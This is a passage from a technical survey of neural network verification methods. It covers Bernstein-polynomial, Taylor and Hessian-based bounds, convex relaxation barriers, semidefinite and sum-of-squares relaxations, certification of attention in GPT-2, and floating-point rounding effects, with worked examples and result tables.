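
which is at most 2.5 on the box.

Another hidden layer would put this quadratic inside a second quadratic, giving a polynomial of degree four. After k hidden layers the degree is 2^k. Linear bounds avoid this growth because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. They are also easy to maximise over a box, while maximising a general quadratic over a box is already NP-hard.

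### Bernstein polynomials

In *BERN-NN*, Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues (2022) let the degree grow and rely on graphics processors to handle it. They bound the ReLU with Bernstein polynomials. The Bernstein polynomial of degree L is a weighted average of a function's values at L + 1 equally spaced points, with weights that depend on z. For the ReLU on [−2, 2] with L = 2, the three values are 0, 0 and 2, and the result is the parabola above. With L = 1, the result is CROWN's upper line. With L = 4, the upper bound in the example falls from 2.5 to 2.375.

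The Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU lies above it, and the gap is largest at z = 0. Shifting the polynomial down by that gap therefore gives a sound lower bound. Bernstein form also makes a polynomial's range easy to bound, because the polynomial stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. In the example with L = 2, the coefficients run from 0 to 2.5, while the polynomial's true range is [0.25, 2.5].

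Memory is the main obstacle. With L = 2 and six hidden layers, the bounds have degree 64 in each input, so for a network with four inputs, each polynomial has 65⁴ (about 18 million) coefficients. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues offer an option to replace the polynomials with linear bounds every few layers, which limits the degree but loses some precision. They did not use this option in their comparison on six ReLU controllers. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounding functions over input boxes of five sizes.

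| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Gap, α-CROWN | Gap, BERN-NN | Time, α-CROWN | Time, BERN-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 20 | 3.1 | 1.62 | 2.9 s | 0.84 s |
| 2 | 2 × 20 | 5.50 | 5.4 | 3.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 2 | 2 × 20 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 3.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 3 | 2 × 20 | 17.0 | 6.21 | 3.1 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 | 2 × 100 | 77.7 | 35.9 | 3.8 s | 41.7 s |
| 4 | 3 × 20 | 2.4 | 1.38 | 4.1 s | 3.3 s |

BERN-NN has the smaller gap on five of the six controllers, but the measure is unfair to α-CROWN, which chooses its slopes to improve the worst-case bound rather than the average gap. On four of the controllers, α-CROWN scores worse than a simpler linear method that does no optimisation. All the networks are shallow, with at most four inputs. In a separate test on random networks, the running time began to rise steeply beyond seven inputs.

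The paper also overstates the advantage for a single neuron. It measures the area between the upper and lower bounds on the ReLU over [−6, 10], and reports 80 for both CROWN-style lines and zonotopes and 37.5 for quadratic Bernstein bounds. CROWN's area is 80 only when the lower line is 0. With the better lower line z, it is 48. The correct area for a zonotope is 60.

A successor by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, in *BERN-NN-IBF*, improves the quadratic lower bound. For a neuron with input in [l, u], they find the convex quadratic below the ReLU that leaves the smallest area. Only three candidates can be the best: 0, z, and

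z(z − l)/(u − l).

On [−6, 10], the third is the best and reduces the area between the quadratic bounds from 37.5 to 26.7. If one side of zero is more than twice as long as the other, one of CROWN's two lines, 0 or z, is tighter than the parabola. The new version also stores each polynomial in two-dimensional arrays instead of an array with one dimension per input, which addresses the exponential growth of memory with the number of inputs.

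### AutoBound: folding the excess into an interval

There is a way to compose polynomial bounds without letting the degree grow. AutoBound, which Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, developed at Google, uses polynomials whose last coefficient is an interval. For a function of one variable, a centre c and a chosen degree k, it produces an enclosure of the form

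f(x) ∈ (Taylor polynomial of degree k − 1 at c) + I · (x − c)^k,

where I is an interval. The enclosure holds over a chosen range of x, and at c it is exact.

One of their examples is f(x) = exp(x²) on [−0.5, 0.5], with c = 0.2 and k = 2. Let t = x − 0.2 and v = x². AutoBound proceeds as follows:

1. The square needs no approximation: v = 0.04 + 0.4t + t².
2. For v in [0, 0.25], the exponential satisfies exp(v) ∈ 1.041 + 1.041(v − 0.04) + [0.514, 0.559](v − 0.04)².
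3. Putting the first formula into the second gives a polynomial of degree four, with t³ and t⁴ terms whose coefficients are [0.411, 0.447] and [0.514, 0.559].
4. Since t lies in [−0.7, 0.3], t³ is t² times a number in [−0.7, 0.3], and t⁴ is t² times a number in [0, 0.49]. Both terms therefore fold into the t² term.

The result is exp(x²) ∈ 1.041 + 0.416t + [0.82, 1.54]t². The degree is back to two, so the same steps work for every later operation.

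Folding loosens the bound. The squared term in step 2 equals t²(0.4 + t)², which is never negative. Using this fact would narrow the last coefficient to [1.04, 1.31]. AutoBound expands the square and bounds its parts separately, so it loses precision on squares, as ∂-CROWN and zonotopes do.

The interval in step 2 is narrower than the range of half the second derivative. For exp(v) with v in [0, 0.25], that range is [0.5, 0.642], while AutoBound uses [0.514, 0.559]. The narrower interval is sound because the error of a first-order Taylor polynomial depends on an average of the second derivative between the centre and x, rather than on its extreme values. Streeter and Dillon use the narrowest possible interval for each elementary function they cover in this way, including the ReLU and softplus. As a result, the final interval I does not bound the function's derivatives away from c.

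Streeter (2023), in *Beyond automatic differentiation*, notes that AutoBound's memory use grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so it suits functions with few inputs. Its main application is bounding a network's training loss as a function of one variable, the learning rate (the size of a training step). An upper bound on that function can be used to find a step size that is guaranteed not to increase the loss. For a network with two hidden layers, AutoBound's quadratic bounds on this function were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic on the second derivative.

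### A tangent plane and a bounded Hessian

AutoBound composes Taylor bounds one operation at a time. The alternative is to expand the whole network at once. Automatic differentiation gives the exact value and gradient at the centre c of a region, so only the remainder needs a bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab do this in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*. If no second derivative of f in any direction exceeds γ, then

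f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + ∇f(c) · δ + ½γ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ.

For a network with one hidden layer, they can keep more detail. The Hessian is then a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is a fixed matrix times the second derivative of that neuron's activation. Bounding the second derivatives, with attention to the sign of each output weight, gives one matrix above the Hessian and another below it. Deeper networks make such matrices hard to derive, so the method falls back on a single number,

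γ = the sum over hidden layers of (stretch)² × (sensitivity).

The stretch is the largest factor by which the network up to that layer can magnify a change in the input. Each neuron in the layer has a bound on its activation's second derivative and a bound on how strongly its output affects f. The sensitivity is the largest product of these two bounds for any neuron in the layer.

Multiplying the layers' norms gives a crude bound on the stretch. To improve it, Sharifi and Fazlyab write each activation as a straight line plus a remainder. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so if tanh(z) = z/2 + r(z), the slope of r lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The linear parts of successive layers combine into one matrix, which keeps any cancellation between their weights, and only the remainders need separate norms.

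A test of the tangent-plane method used a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The task was to bound the states that the quadrotor can reach in ten time steps, and each method split boxes until the gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most 0.01. The tangent-plane method needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, while an older method that uses only a Lipschitz constant needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds.

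Better constants helped further. Another run replaced the line-and-remainder bound on the stretch with LipSDP, the semidefinite method for Lipschitz constants. This halved the number of branches to 0.46 million and cut the time from 375 to 181 seconds. The semidefinite problems took only seven seconds because the program solves them once and reuses the constants.

### HiTaB: bounding how fast the Hessian changes

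Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one derivative further. Their method, HiTaB, also evaluates the Hessian at the centre and bounds how fast it can change. It needs three constants: L0 limits how fast the output changes, L1 how fast the gradient changes, and L2 how fast the Hessian changes. For all inputs within distance ε of c, this gives three upper bounds on f:

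| Name | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | f(c) + L0·ε |
| First-order | f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·ε + ½·L1·ε² |
| Second-order | f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·ε + ½·λ·ε² + ⅙·L2·ε³ |

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c (the strongest upward curvature in any direction), or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Each bound is named after the highest derivative that HiTaB evaluates at the centre. All three bounds are on the output itself, an expression of order zero.

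Comparing the formulas shows when the extra derivative helps. The first-order bound is at least as tight as the zeroth-order bound if

ε ≤ 2(L0 − ‖∇f(c)‖)/L1,

and the second-order bound is at least as tight as the first-order bound if

ε ≤ 3(L1 − λ)/L2.

Both conditions are more likely to hold on small regions. HiTaB computes all three bounds and keeps the smallest, which takes almost no extra work once it has the second-order bound.

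For example, a single tanh neuron, f(x) = tanh x, has constants L0 = 1, L1 = 0.77 and L2 = 2. At c = 0.5 the slope is 0.786 and the curvature is negative, so λ = 0.

| ε | True maximum | Zeroth-order | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.545 | 0.541 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 1.462 | 1.633 | 1.582 |

At ε = 1, the bound that uses no derivatives at the centre is the tightest of the three, but all three are looser than the obvious bound tanh x ≤ 1.

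### The rule for one layer

The difficult constant is L2, which is in effect a bound on third derivatives. HiTaB computes it layer by layer. Suppose there is one neuron per layer with weight 1, and M1, M2 and M3 bound the first three derivatives of the network so far. After another activation σ, the new bound on the third derivative is

max|σ‴| · M1³ + 3 · max|σ″| · M1 · M2 + max|σ′| · M3.

This is the chain rule for third derivatives with every factor replaced by its largest size. The general version uses matrix norms and sums over neurons, but it has the same three kinds of term.

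For tanh(tanh x), the rule gives a bound of 2 + 3 × 0.77 × 0.77 + 2 = 5.78. At x = 0, where |σ‴| is largest, the true third derivative has size 4. The middle term is zero there because σ″(0) = 0, but the rule still adds an upper bound for that term.

Entesari and Fazlyab believe that theirs is the first tractable method for bounding how fast a network's Hessian changes. But a recursion published by Haugen and colleagues in 2025 already bounds derivatives of every order for tanh networks, and bounds on the third derivatives are enough to obtain L2.

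### The quadrotor again

HiTaB's experiment also uses a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller of the same size. It compares HiTaB with the first-order method of Sharifi and Fazlyab at two tolerances for the gap between upper and lower bounds. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Branches, first-order | Branches, HiTaB | Time, first-order | Time, HiTaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
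| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB needs about an eighth of the branches and a third of the time. At the stricter tolerance it needs about a quarter of the branches, and the difference in time is smaller than the variation between runs. Each branch takes longer because HiTaB computes a full Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. The program runs on a CPU, so the relative times might differ on a GPU.

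The advantage did not grow at the stricter tolerance, even though the boxes are smaller there and the cubic remainder matters less. The second-order formula is probably the reason. It maximises the gradient and curvature terms separately, although their worst directions may differ, and it ignores negative curvature. The resulting error shrinks only with ε², as it does for the first-order bound. In the tanh example at ε = 0.1, the second-order bound is 0.004 too high, almost entirely because it ignores the negative curvature. Including that curvature would give 0.5375, compared with the true maximum of 0.5370. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter ways of maximising the quadratic and cubic terms together, but found the gains modest for the extra computation.

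### Limiting the derivatives during training

The constants in these methods can grow very quickly with depth. If every layer can double a change in its input, each added layer doubles the bound on M1 and multiplies the bound on M1³ by eight. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) prevents this by training networks in which no hidden layer can stretch a change. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its largest stretch factor. A constant γ then sets the Lipschitz bound of the whole network.

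With this design and H hidden layers, every partial derivative of the Hessian has norm at most

γ²(1.5 · H(H − 1) · max|σ″|² + H · max|σ‴|),

and the Hessian itself has norm at most γ^1.5 · H · max|σ″|. The Hessian bound has one term per hidden layer, so it grows linearly with depth. The third-derivative bound also has terms for pairs of layers, so it grows quadratically. For tanh and γ = 1 the values are:

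| Hidden layers | Bound on second derivatives | Bound on third derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 6.16 | 65.8 |

Wei and colleagues use these networks as control Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles at a target state. Such a function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system moves. The paper also allows for bounded disturbances, in which case the system only has to end up near the target. The decrease condition contains the gradient of V, so the condition's Lipschitz constant depends on the Hessian of V, and bounding the condition's curvature requires third derivatives of V.

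Their branch-and-bound algorithm uses Taylor bounds similar to HiTaB's and runs on a graphics processor. They tested it on six systems, including a cart-pole and a robot arm, and report that the higher-order bounds make verification much faster. However, one stopping rule lets the algorithm report success when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a tolerance δ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. This proves only that the condition holds up to an error of δ.

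Restricting the layers makes the networks less expressive. Wei and colleagues reply that multiplying a Lyapunov function V by any positive constant gives another valid Lyapunov function, so V can always be scaled to meet a given Lipschitz limit. But scaling V down also shrinks the margin by which it satisfies the decrease condition, so scaling alone doesn't make the proof easier. The main advantage of the restriction is that the derivative bounds grow slowly with depth.

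### What a norm leaves out

A norm reduces a matrix of derivatives to one number, which makes the computation fast but discards the signs and directions that entry-by-entry bounds keep. For example, f(x1, x2) = tanh(x1) − tanh(x2) on [0, 1]² curves downwards in x1 and upwards in x2, because tanh bends downwards on this range. The matrix bound that Sharifi and Fazlyab use for one hidden layer keeps these signs, so it adds a curvature term of at most ½ × 0.77 × δ2² to the upper bound. The norm bound adds ½ × 0.77 × (δ1² + δ2²), as if f curved upwards in both directions.

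The loss is greater for boxes with many inputs. HiTaB's constants describe Euclidean distance, so its bound has to cover the corners of the box, which are √n times as far from the centre as the faces. For a box that extends ε to either side of c, the curvature term becomes ½nλε² and the cubic term is multiplied by n^1.5. These factors are 6 and about 15 for six inputs, and 784 and 21,952 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. If the function curves in only one coordinate, the true curvature term is ½λε², so the factor n only loosens the bound. Wei and colleagues avoid this loss by using the absolute values of the Hessian's entries instead of its largest eigenvalue, although their remainder term still uses a norm.

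Sharifi and Fazlyab compared their method directly with linear bound propagation once, on a single time step of a two-dimensional system whose controller had only 20 hidden neurons. Both methods used the same splitting scheme.

| Bounding method | Average number of branches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8.5 | 15.6 s |
| CROWN | 1 | 3.3 s |
| Zeroth-order | 4 | 0.12 s |
| First-order | 3.5 | 0.04 s |

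CROWN was tight enough without splitting, while the Taylor method needed to split. The Taylor method was still about 80 times faster, but some of CROWN's 3.3 seconds is probably start-up time, since the network is tiny. HiTaB's experiment did not include CROWN, so it does not show whether the second-order bound would be as tight as CROWN's.

Depth also makes norm bounds looser and can increase running time. On random tanh networks with two inputs, the method of Sharifi and Fazlyab took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three. A method based on polynomial zonotopes, which add products of noise terms to ordinary zonotopes, took at most 0.17 seconds, but its bounds were looser.

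A norm bound on the Hessian is of little use for properties of the derivatives, because it limits the size of ∂²u/∂x² but not its sign. HiTaB's constant L2 is more useful, because the second derivative at a point can differ from its value at the centre by at most L2 times the distance. For tanh within 0.1 of x = 0.5, this bounds the second derivative to [−0.93, −0.53], while the true range is [−0.76, −0.65]. This is a sound degree-zero bound on a second-order expression, but Entesari and Fazlyab use it only as a step towards bounding the output.

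## What relaxing one operation at a time cannot prove

In the two-neuron example from the section on CROWN, no choice of lines gives an upper bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. Several theorems, under different assumptions, show how general this kind of gap is. Some no longer apply once a verifier splits the problem or relaxes several operations together.

### Exact verification is NP-hard

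Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output on a given input region is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it, one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size, would yield such an algorithm for every problem in the large class NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-hardness in 2017, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in it.

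The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a network can compute each part:

- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1.
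- "All n clauses are true" means that the clause values add up to n.
- The inputs are real numbers, so something must force them to be 0 or 1. The sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only at those two points.

A verifier that could always determine whether the network reaches these output values would therefore solve every such puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value.

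The difficulty comes from the number of neurons that can be either on or off. Once the state of each neuron is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. With k uncertain neurons there are up to 2^k such programs, so the problem is tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

Products cause the same difficulty without any ReLUs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies attention, the operation in language models that sets how strongly each token (a word or word fragment) draws on the others. Attention scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their entries. If two tokens vary within boxes and one of them is the query, the token that draws on the others, finding the worst case is NP-hard. When the score can change by an amount of order one, even approximating the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range is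 NP-hard. If the query is fixed, each score is linear in the other token, and the worst case can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that is exact on every network, but α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the instances in the 2026 competition.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows where methods lose precision when they relax each nonlinear function separately, in terms of its own input. NP-hardness alone does not show this. For an uncertain ReLU with input z in [l, u], the tightest relaxation in terms of z alone is the triangle between CROWN's upper line and the two lower lines 0 and z.

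These inequalities for all the neurons, together with the equations of the linear layers, form a linear program. CROWN and zonotopes use looser versions of the same constraints, so their bounds cannot be tighter than the program's optimum. For tanh, the tightest region has curved sides, which makes the problem convex but not linear, and the same argument applies.

In the two-neuron example the program's optimum is exactly 3, at the input (1, 0).

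α-CROWN does not break this barrier, even though it can beat a linear program whose neuron ranges are fixed in advance. Salman and colleagues compute each range [l, u] with the same kind of linear program, layer by layer. α-CROWN's ranges can never be narrower than these, so neither can its final bound be tighter.

Another approach keeps the nonlinear functions exact and attaches a multiplier to each of the original equations. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from this dual problem equals the best bound from relaxing the functions first. The proof assumes that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer share an input, which holds for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and max pooling with non-overlapping windows. The chain rule violates this assumption, because σ(y) and σ′(y) share the input y and one slope multiplies several entries of the Jacobian. Relaxing such functions separately also ignores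 their shared inputs, so relaxing the layer jointly could give a tighter bound.

Salman and colleagues tested how much the barrier matters by solving the linear programs for image classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. This took more than 22 years of processor time because every neuron needs its own programs. The optimum was only slightly better than the bound from a much faster method. To fool the classifiers, an attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the fast method could prove harmless. The true limit lies between the two, so part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would also work, but better lines alone could close little of it.

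### Choosing a network that is easy to bound

The barrier applies to a given network, and another network may compute the same function and be easier to bound. Tang (2022) finds in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that the tightness of linear relaxations can depend heavily on the weights that training produces. Other researchers have asked what the best possible weights could achieve.

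Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and also has interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range on every box. The theorem does not give a practical way to train such a network.

Exact bounds are a different matter. Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that for any network that classifies as few as three points, some true property of those points is beyond interval analysis. In 2024, Baader and colleagues extended the question to tighter relaxations. These are exact for a larger class of functions of one variable than intervals are, but with two variables even the triangle relaxation fails on the function max(x1, x2). No finite ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on every input box. The obvious network is

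max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

On [0, 1]², the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], and its upper line gives the upper bound (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the true maximum is 1. A different network may have exact bounds on this box, but its bounds must be loose on some other box.

### Separate maxima and the joint maximum

Smooth functions have their own barrier. Ataei calls it a second-order effect, meaning it involves terms quadratic in the size of the input change. The property is still of order zero because it is a bound on an output.

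Replacing the two ReLUs of the example with squares gives

q = (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2x1² + 2x2²,

which is at most 4 on [−1, 1]². The input z of each square lies in [−2, 2]. Any line above z² on this interval is at least 4 at both ends, so it is also at least 4 in the middle, at z = 0. Both inputs are 0 at the point (0, 0), so two such lines add up to at least 8 there. The first square can reach 4 and so can the second, but not at the same point.

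Ataei's theorem generalises this argument. Take a region that is symmetric about a centre, and subtract from the function its value and its linear part at the centre. What remains is a sum of remainders, one for each operation. Any linear function above a remainder at two opposite corners of the operation's input box is, at the centre, at least the average of the two corner values. The centre of the region is the centre of all these boxes at once, so the separate losses add up:

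upper bound ≥ the sum over operations of max(0, the largest average over a pair of opposite corners).

For an operation with one input, the term is at least ½κω², where κ ≥ 0 is a lower bound on the curvature and ω is the half-width of the input range. For a product, the term is the product of the two inputs' half-widths, which equals the largest gap of a McCormick envelope.

The theorem assumes twice-differentiable operations whose inputs are linear in the change. It extends to deeper networks, using the coefficients from backward substitution. It does not directly cover a function whose linear part has not been removed, because the worst point may lie far from the centre.

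When the region is a ball of radius ρ and each operation has one input and constant upward curvature, the true maximum is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of a matrix Q that combines all the curvatures. The separate bounds add up to at least ½ρ² times the sum of Q's eigenvalues. The ratio of this sum to the largest eigenvalue is 1 if the function curves in a single direction, and grows with the number of directions. GPT-2 small has 768 entries per token, and its layer normalisation step rescales each token by the variance of those entries. Relaxing the variance one entry at a time makes the variance's quadratic term 767 times too large.

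Ataei tested the prediction on parts of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. He changed one token slightly at the input of a block of layers and bounded the remainder in 132 cases. The theory predicted that separate relaxations would be too loose by a factor of between 33 and 722, with a median of 140. The number of curved directions accounts for a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from terms of opposite sign that do not cancel and from products whose factors do not peak at the same point.

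For all but the largest changes, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum. The cases ranked almost identically by predicted and actual looseness, with a correlation of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the theorem describes the main source of error in these computations, but only for small changes, where the remainder is nearly quadratic.

The choice of slopes does not affect the limit for a single layer of operations. For deeper networks, it does not affect the limit's leading term if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the region shrinks. In a related test on whole attention heads, the median ratio of α-CROWN's excess to that of a semidefinite method changed by less than 0.1% between 20 and 500 steps of slope optimisation.

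### Using more inputs or more neurons at once

The convex relaxation barrier assumes that each relaxation sees only the neuron's own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) removes this assumption and relaxes a neuron in terms of all the separate values that make up z. In the two-neuron example, x1 is at most 1 and x2 lies in [−1, 1], so

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2,

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

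Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. Each inequality still involves a single neuron, but neither follows from the range of z alone. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so an algorithm has to find the useful ones as it runs. The paper's fast propagation method proved more than the best possible method within the original barrier.

Multi-neuron relaxations use the connection between neurons' inputs. The k-ReLU method, as Roth explains, bounds sums and differences of the inputs to a small group of neurons, then derives joint bounds on their outputs. In the example, z1 + z2 = 2x1 and z1 − z2 = 2x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond inside the square [−2, 2]². The tightest linear upper bound on the sum of the two outputs over this diamond is the cutting plane from the section on CROWN.

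Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons takes too long in a large network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few neurons, which they choose with the rules branch-and-bound verifiers use to pick a neuron to split. They added this to the verifier Marabou and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits. It solved 49% more queries than the basic version and took 17% less time. They compared it only with other methods within Marabou, not with α,β-CROWN.

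### Semidefinite and sum-of-squares programs

The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 exactly determine the output y of a ReLU with input z. A semidefinite relaxation keeps these conditions but replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no linear combination of the variables can have a negative square. This constraint links all the variables, including neurons that a triangle relaxation would treat separately.

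For the two-neuron example the basic semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The relaxation captures the following argument:

1. z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 4, so |z1| + |z2| is at most 2√2.
2. y = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2, so y is at most 1 + √2.

It misses that z1² + z2² reaches 4 only at the corners of the box, where z1 or z2 is zero. Tang mentions earlier work showing that semidefinite relaxation is tight for single-layer networks. But this example has only one hidden layer, so that result must depend on further conditions.

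Sum-of-squares programs extend the idea to higher powers. To prove that the output never exceeds γ, they express γ minus the output as a sum of squared polynomials plus multiples of the constraints. The program's order, chosen in advance, limits the degree of these polynomials. Under a mild technical condition, the bound approaches the true maximum on a bounded region as the order rises. But the matrices grow quickly. With 100 variables, the main matrix has 101 rows at order 1, 5,151 at order 2 and 176,851 at order 3.

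It therefore helps to know when a low order is enough. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that order 2 is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer. Each uncertain neuron may share inputs with at most one other, and the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single combined quantity. The result also requires conditions on the neurons' ranges and on the output. It does not cover the two-neuron example, because those neurons depend on two different combinations, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. In most trained networks, neurons share inputs much more widely than the result allows.

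For attention, Ataei combines a semidefinite relaxation with a more precise treatment of the exponential function. The table gives each bound's median excess over the worst case, as a fraction of the distance the output can move. When the query varies, the worst case is the worst input found by search. The second column gives the size of the change relative to each token.

| Query | Size of change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
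|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases but took longer to compute. When the query read five tokens, the certificate took a median of 10 seconds if the query was fixed and 22 seconds if it varied, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. With thirteen tokens and a varying query, the semidefinite program alone took more than six minutes. These results cover only single attention heads.

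### What splitting can remove

NP-hardness is a limit on every algorithm, including branch and bound, which may need exponentially many cases.

The other limits apply to a single pass over one region. Once splitting has fixed the state of every ReLU, the triangle relaxations become exact and the convex relaxation barrier disappears. Splitting also avoids the limit in the theorem on max(x1, x2), because the function is linear on each side of the line x1 = x2.

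For smooth functions, splitting the input into smaller pieces shrinks the excess, but the true quadratic term and the sum of separate maxima both shrink with the square of each piece's width, so their ratio stays roughly the same. Dividing a quadratic term by 140, the median factor in the GPT-2 test, requires pieces about 12 times narrower in every dimension. That means 140 times as many pieces with two inputs and 2.7 million times as many with six. A joint relaxation that removes the factor can therefore save a great deal of splitting, even if each piece takes longer to bound.

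Ataei also tried splitting on the attention scores, which are far fewer than the inputs. With 24 semidefinite programs per head, the median gap between the certificate and the worst input found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's movement. Enough splits would close the gap completely when the query is fixed, but when it varies, the products between tokens can leave some of the gap open.

### Rounding errors

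All these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). The true function always increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

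The usual interval rule for increasing functions evaluates only the two ends, so it can fail when the computed function is not always increasing. For x in [0, 15.0000029], the rule gives an upper bound of 0.93749994, but the computed function reaches 0.9375 inside the interval. The error is tiny, but later layers can magnify it. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such discrepancies can invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce.

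A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as Tanaka and Yatabe do for differential equations. Optimisation solvers need a further precaution because they stop at an approximate answer. In 230 of 60,154 cases in one of Ataei's preliminary runs, the solver's reported maximum was below a value that the attention head could reach. He therefore recomputes a bound from the solver's multipliers in a way that is valid even if they are slightly wrong, and adds an allowance for rounding. On GPT-2 this typically raised the bound by only 0.0000002.

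These precautions make a proof about the ideal network reliable, but the deployed program can still behave differently. Its results can depend on the order of additions and on the hardware. A proof about outputs still holds for the deployed program if its margin is larger than a proven bound on the program's rounding error. For derivatives, a margin on the ideal network is not enough. For example, SoftSign's slope is positive everywhere, and one can prove that it stays above some positive number on any bounded interval, yet the computed function sometimes decreases as its input increases.

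Verifying the program code itself would avoid this mismatch, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, each verifier gave a correct answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%.

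## What the cases share, where they differ, and why no method covers every order

Every method so far bounds each step of the computation, combines those bounds through the network, and splits the problem when the result is too loose. The methods differ in the orders they reach and the form of their bounds. The last column of the table gives the largest network on which researchers tested each method at its highest order.

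| Method | Highest order in theory | Highest order tested | Form of bounds | Activations | Largest network at that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN and its successors | 0 | 0 | linear | ReLU, tanh and many others | 65,000 neurons |
| Shi and colleagues' Jacobian bounds | 1 | 1 | constant | ReLU | 6 layers, convolutional |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 1 | 1 | linear | tanh | 512 hidden neurons |
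| ∂-CROWN | 2 | 2 | linear | tanh | 500 hidden neurons |
| HiTaB | 3 | 3 | constant | tanh | 64 hidden neurons |
| Zonotopes, Laurel and colleagues | any | 2 | linear | softplus, sigmoid, tanh | 74 hidden neurons |
| Haugen and colleagues | any | 4 | constant | tanh | 768 hidden neurons |
| Hsiang and colleagues | any | 4 | constant | tanh | one Fourier layer |

The methods that reached order four used constant bounds. No linear method has gone beyond order two in an experiment, and only the zonotope construction combines linear bounds with a proof for every order.

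### Differentiating first and bounding afterwards

Combining automatic differentiation with a general program for linear bound propagation could avoid a new derivation for each order. A network's derivative is itself a formula made of additions, products and derivatives of the activation function. Automatic differentiation can write out this formula and differentiate it repeatedly to reach order k. The program could then bound the result like any other computation.

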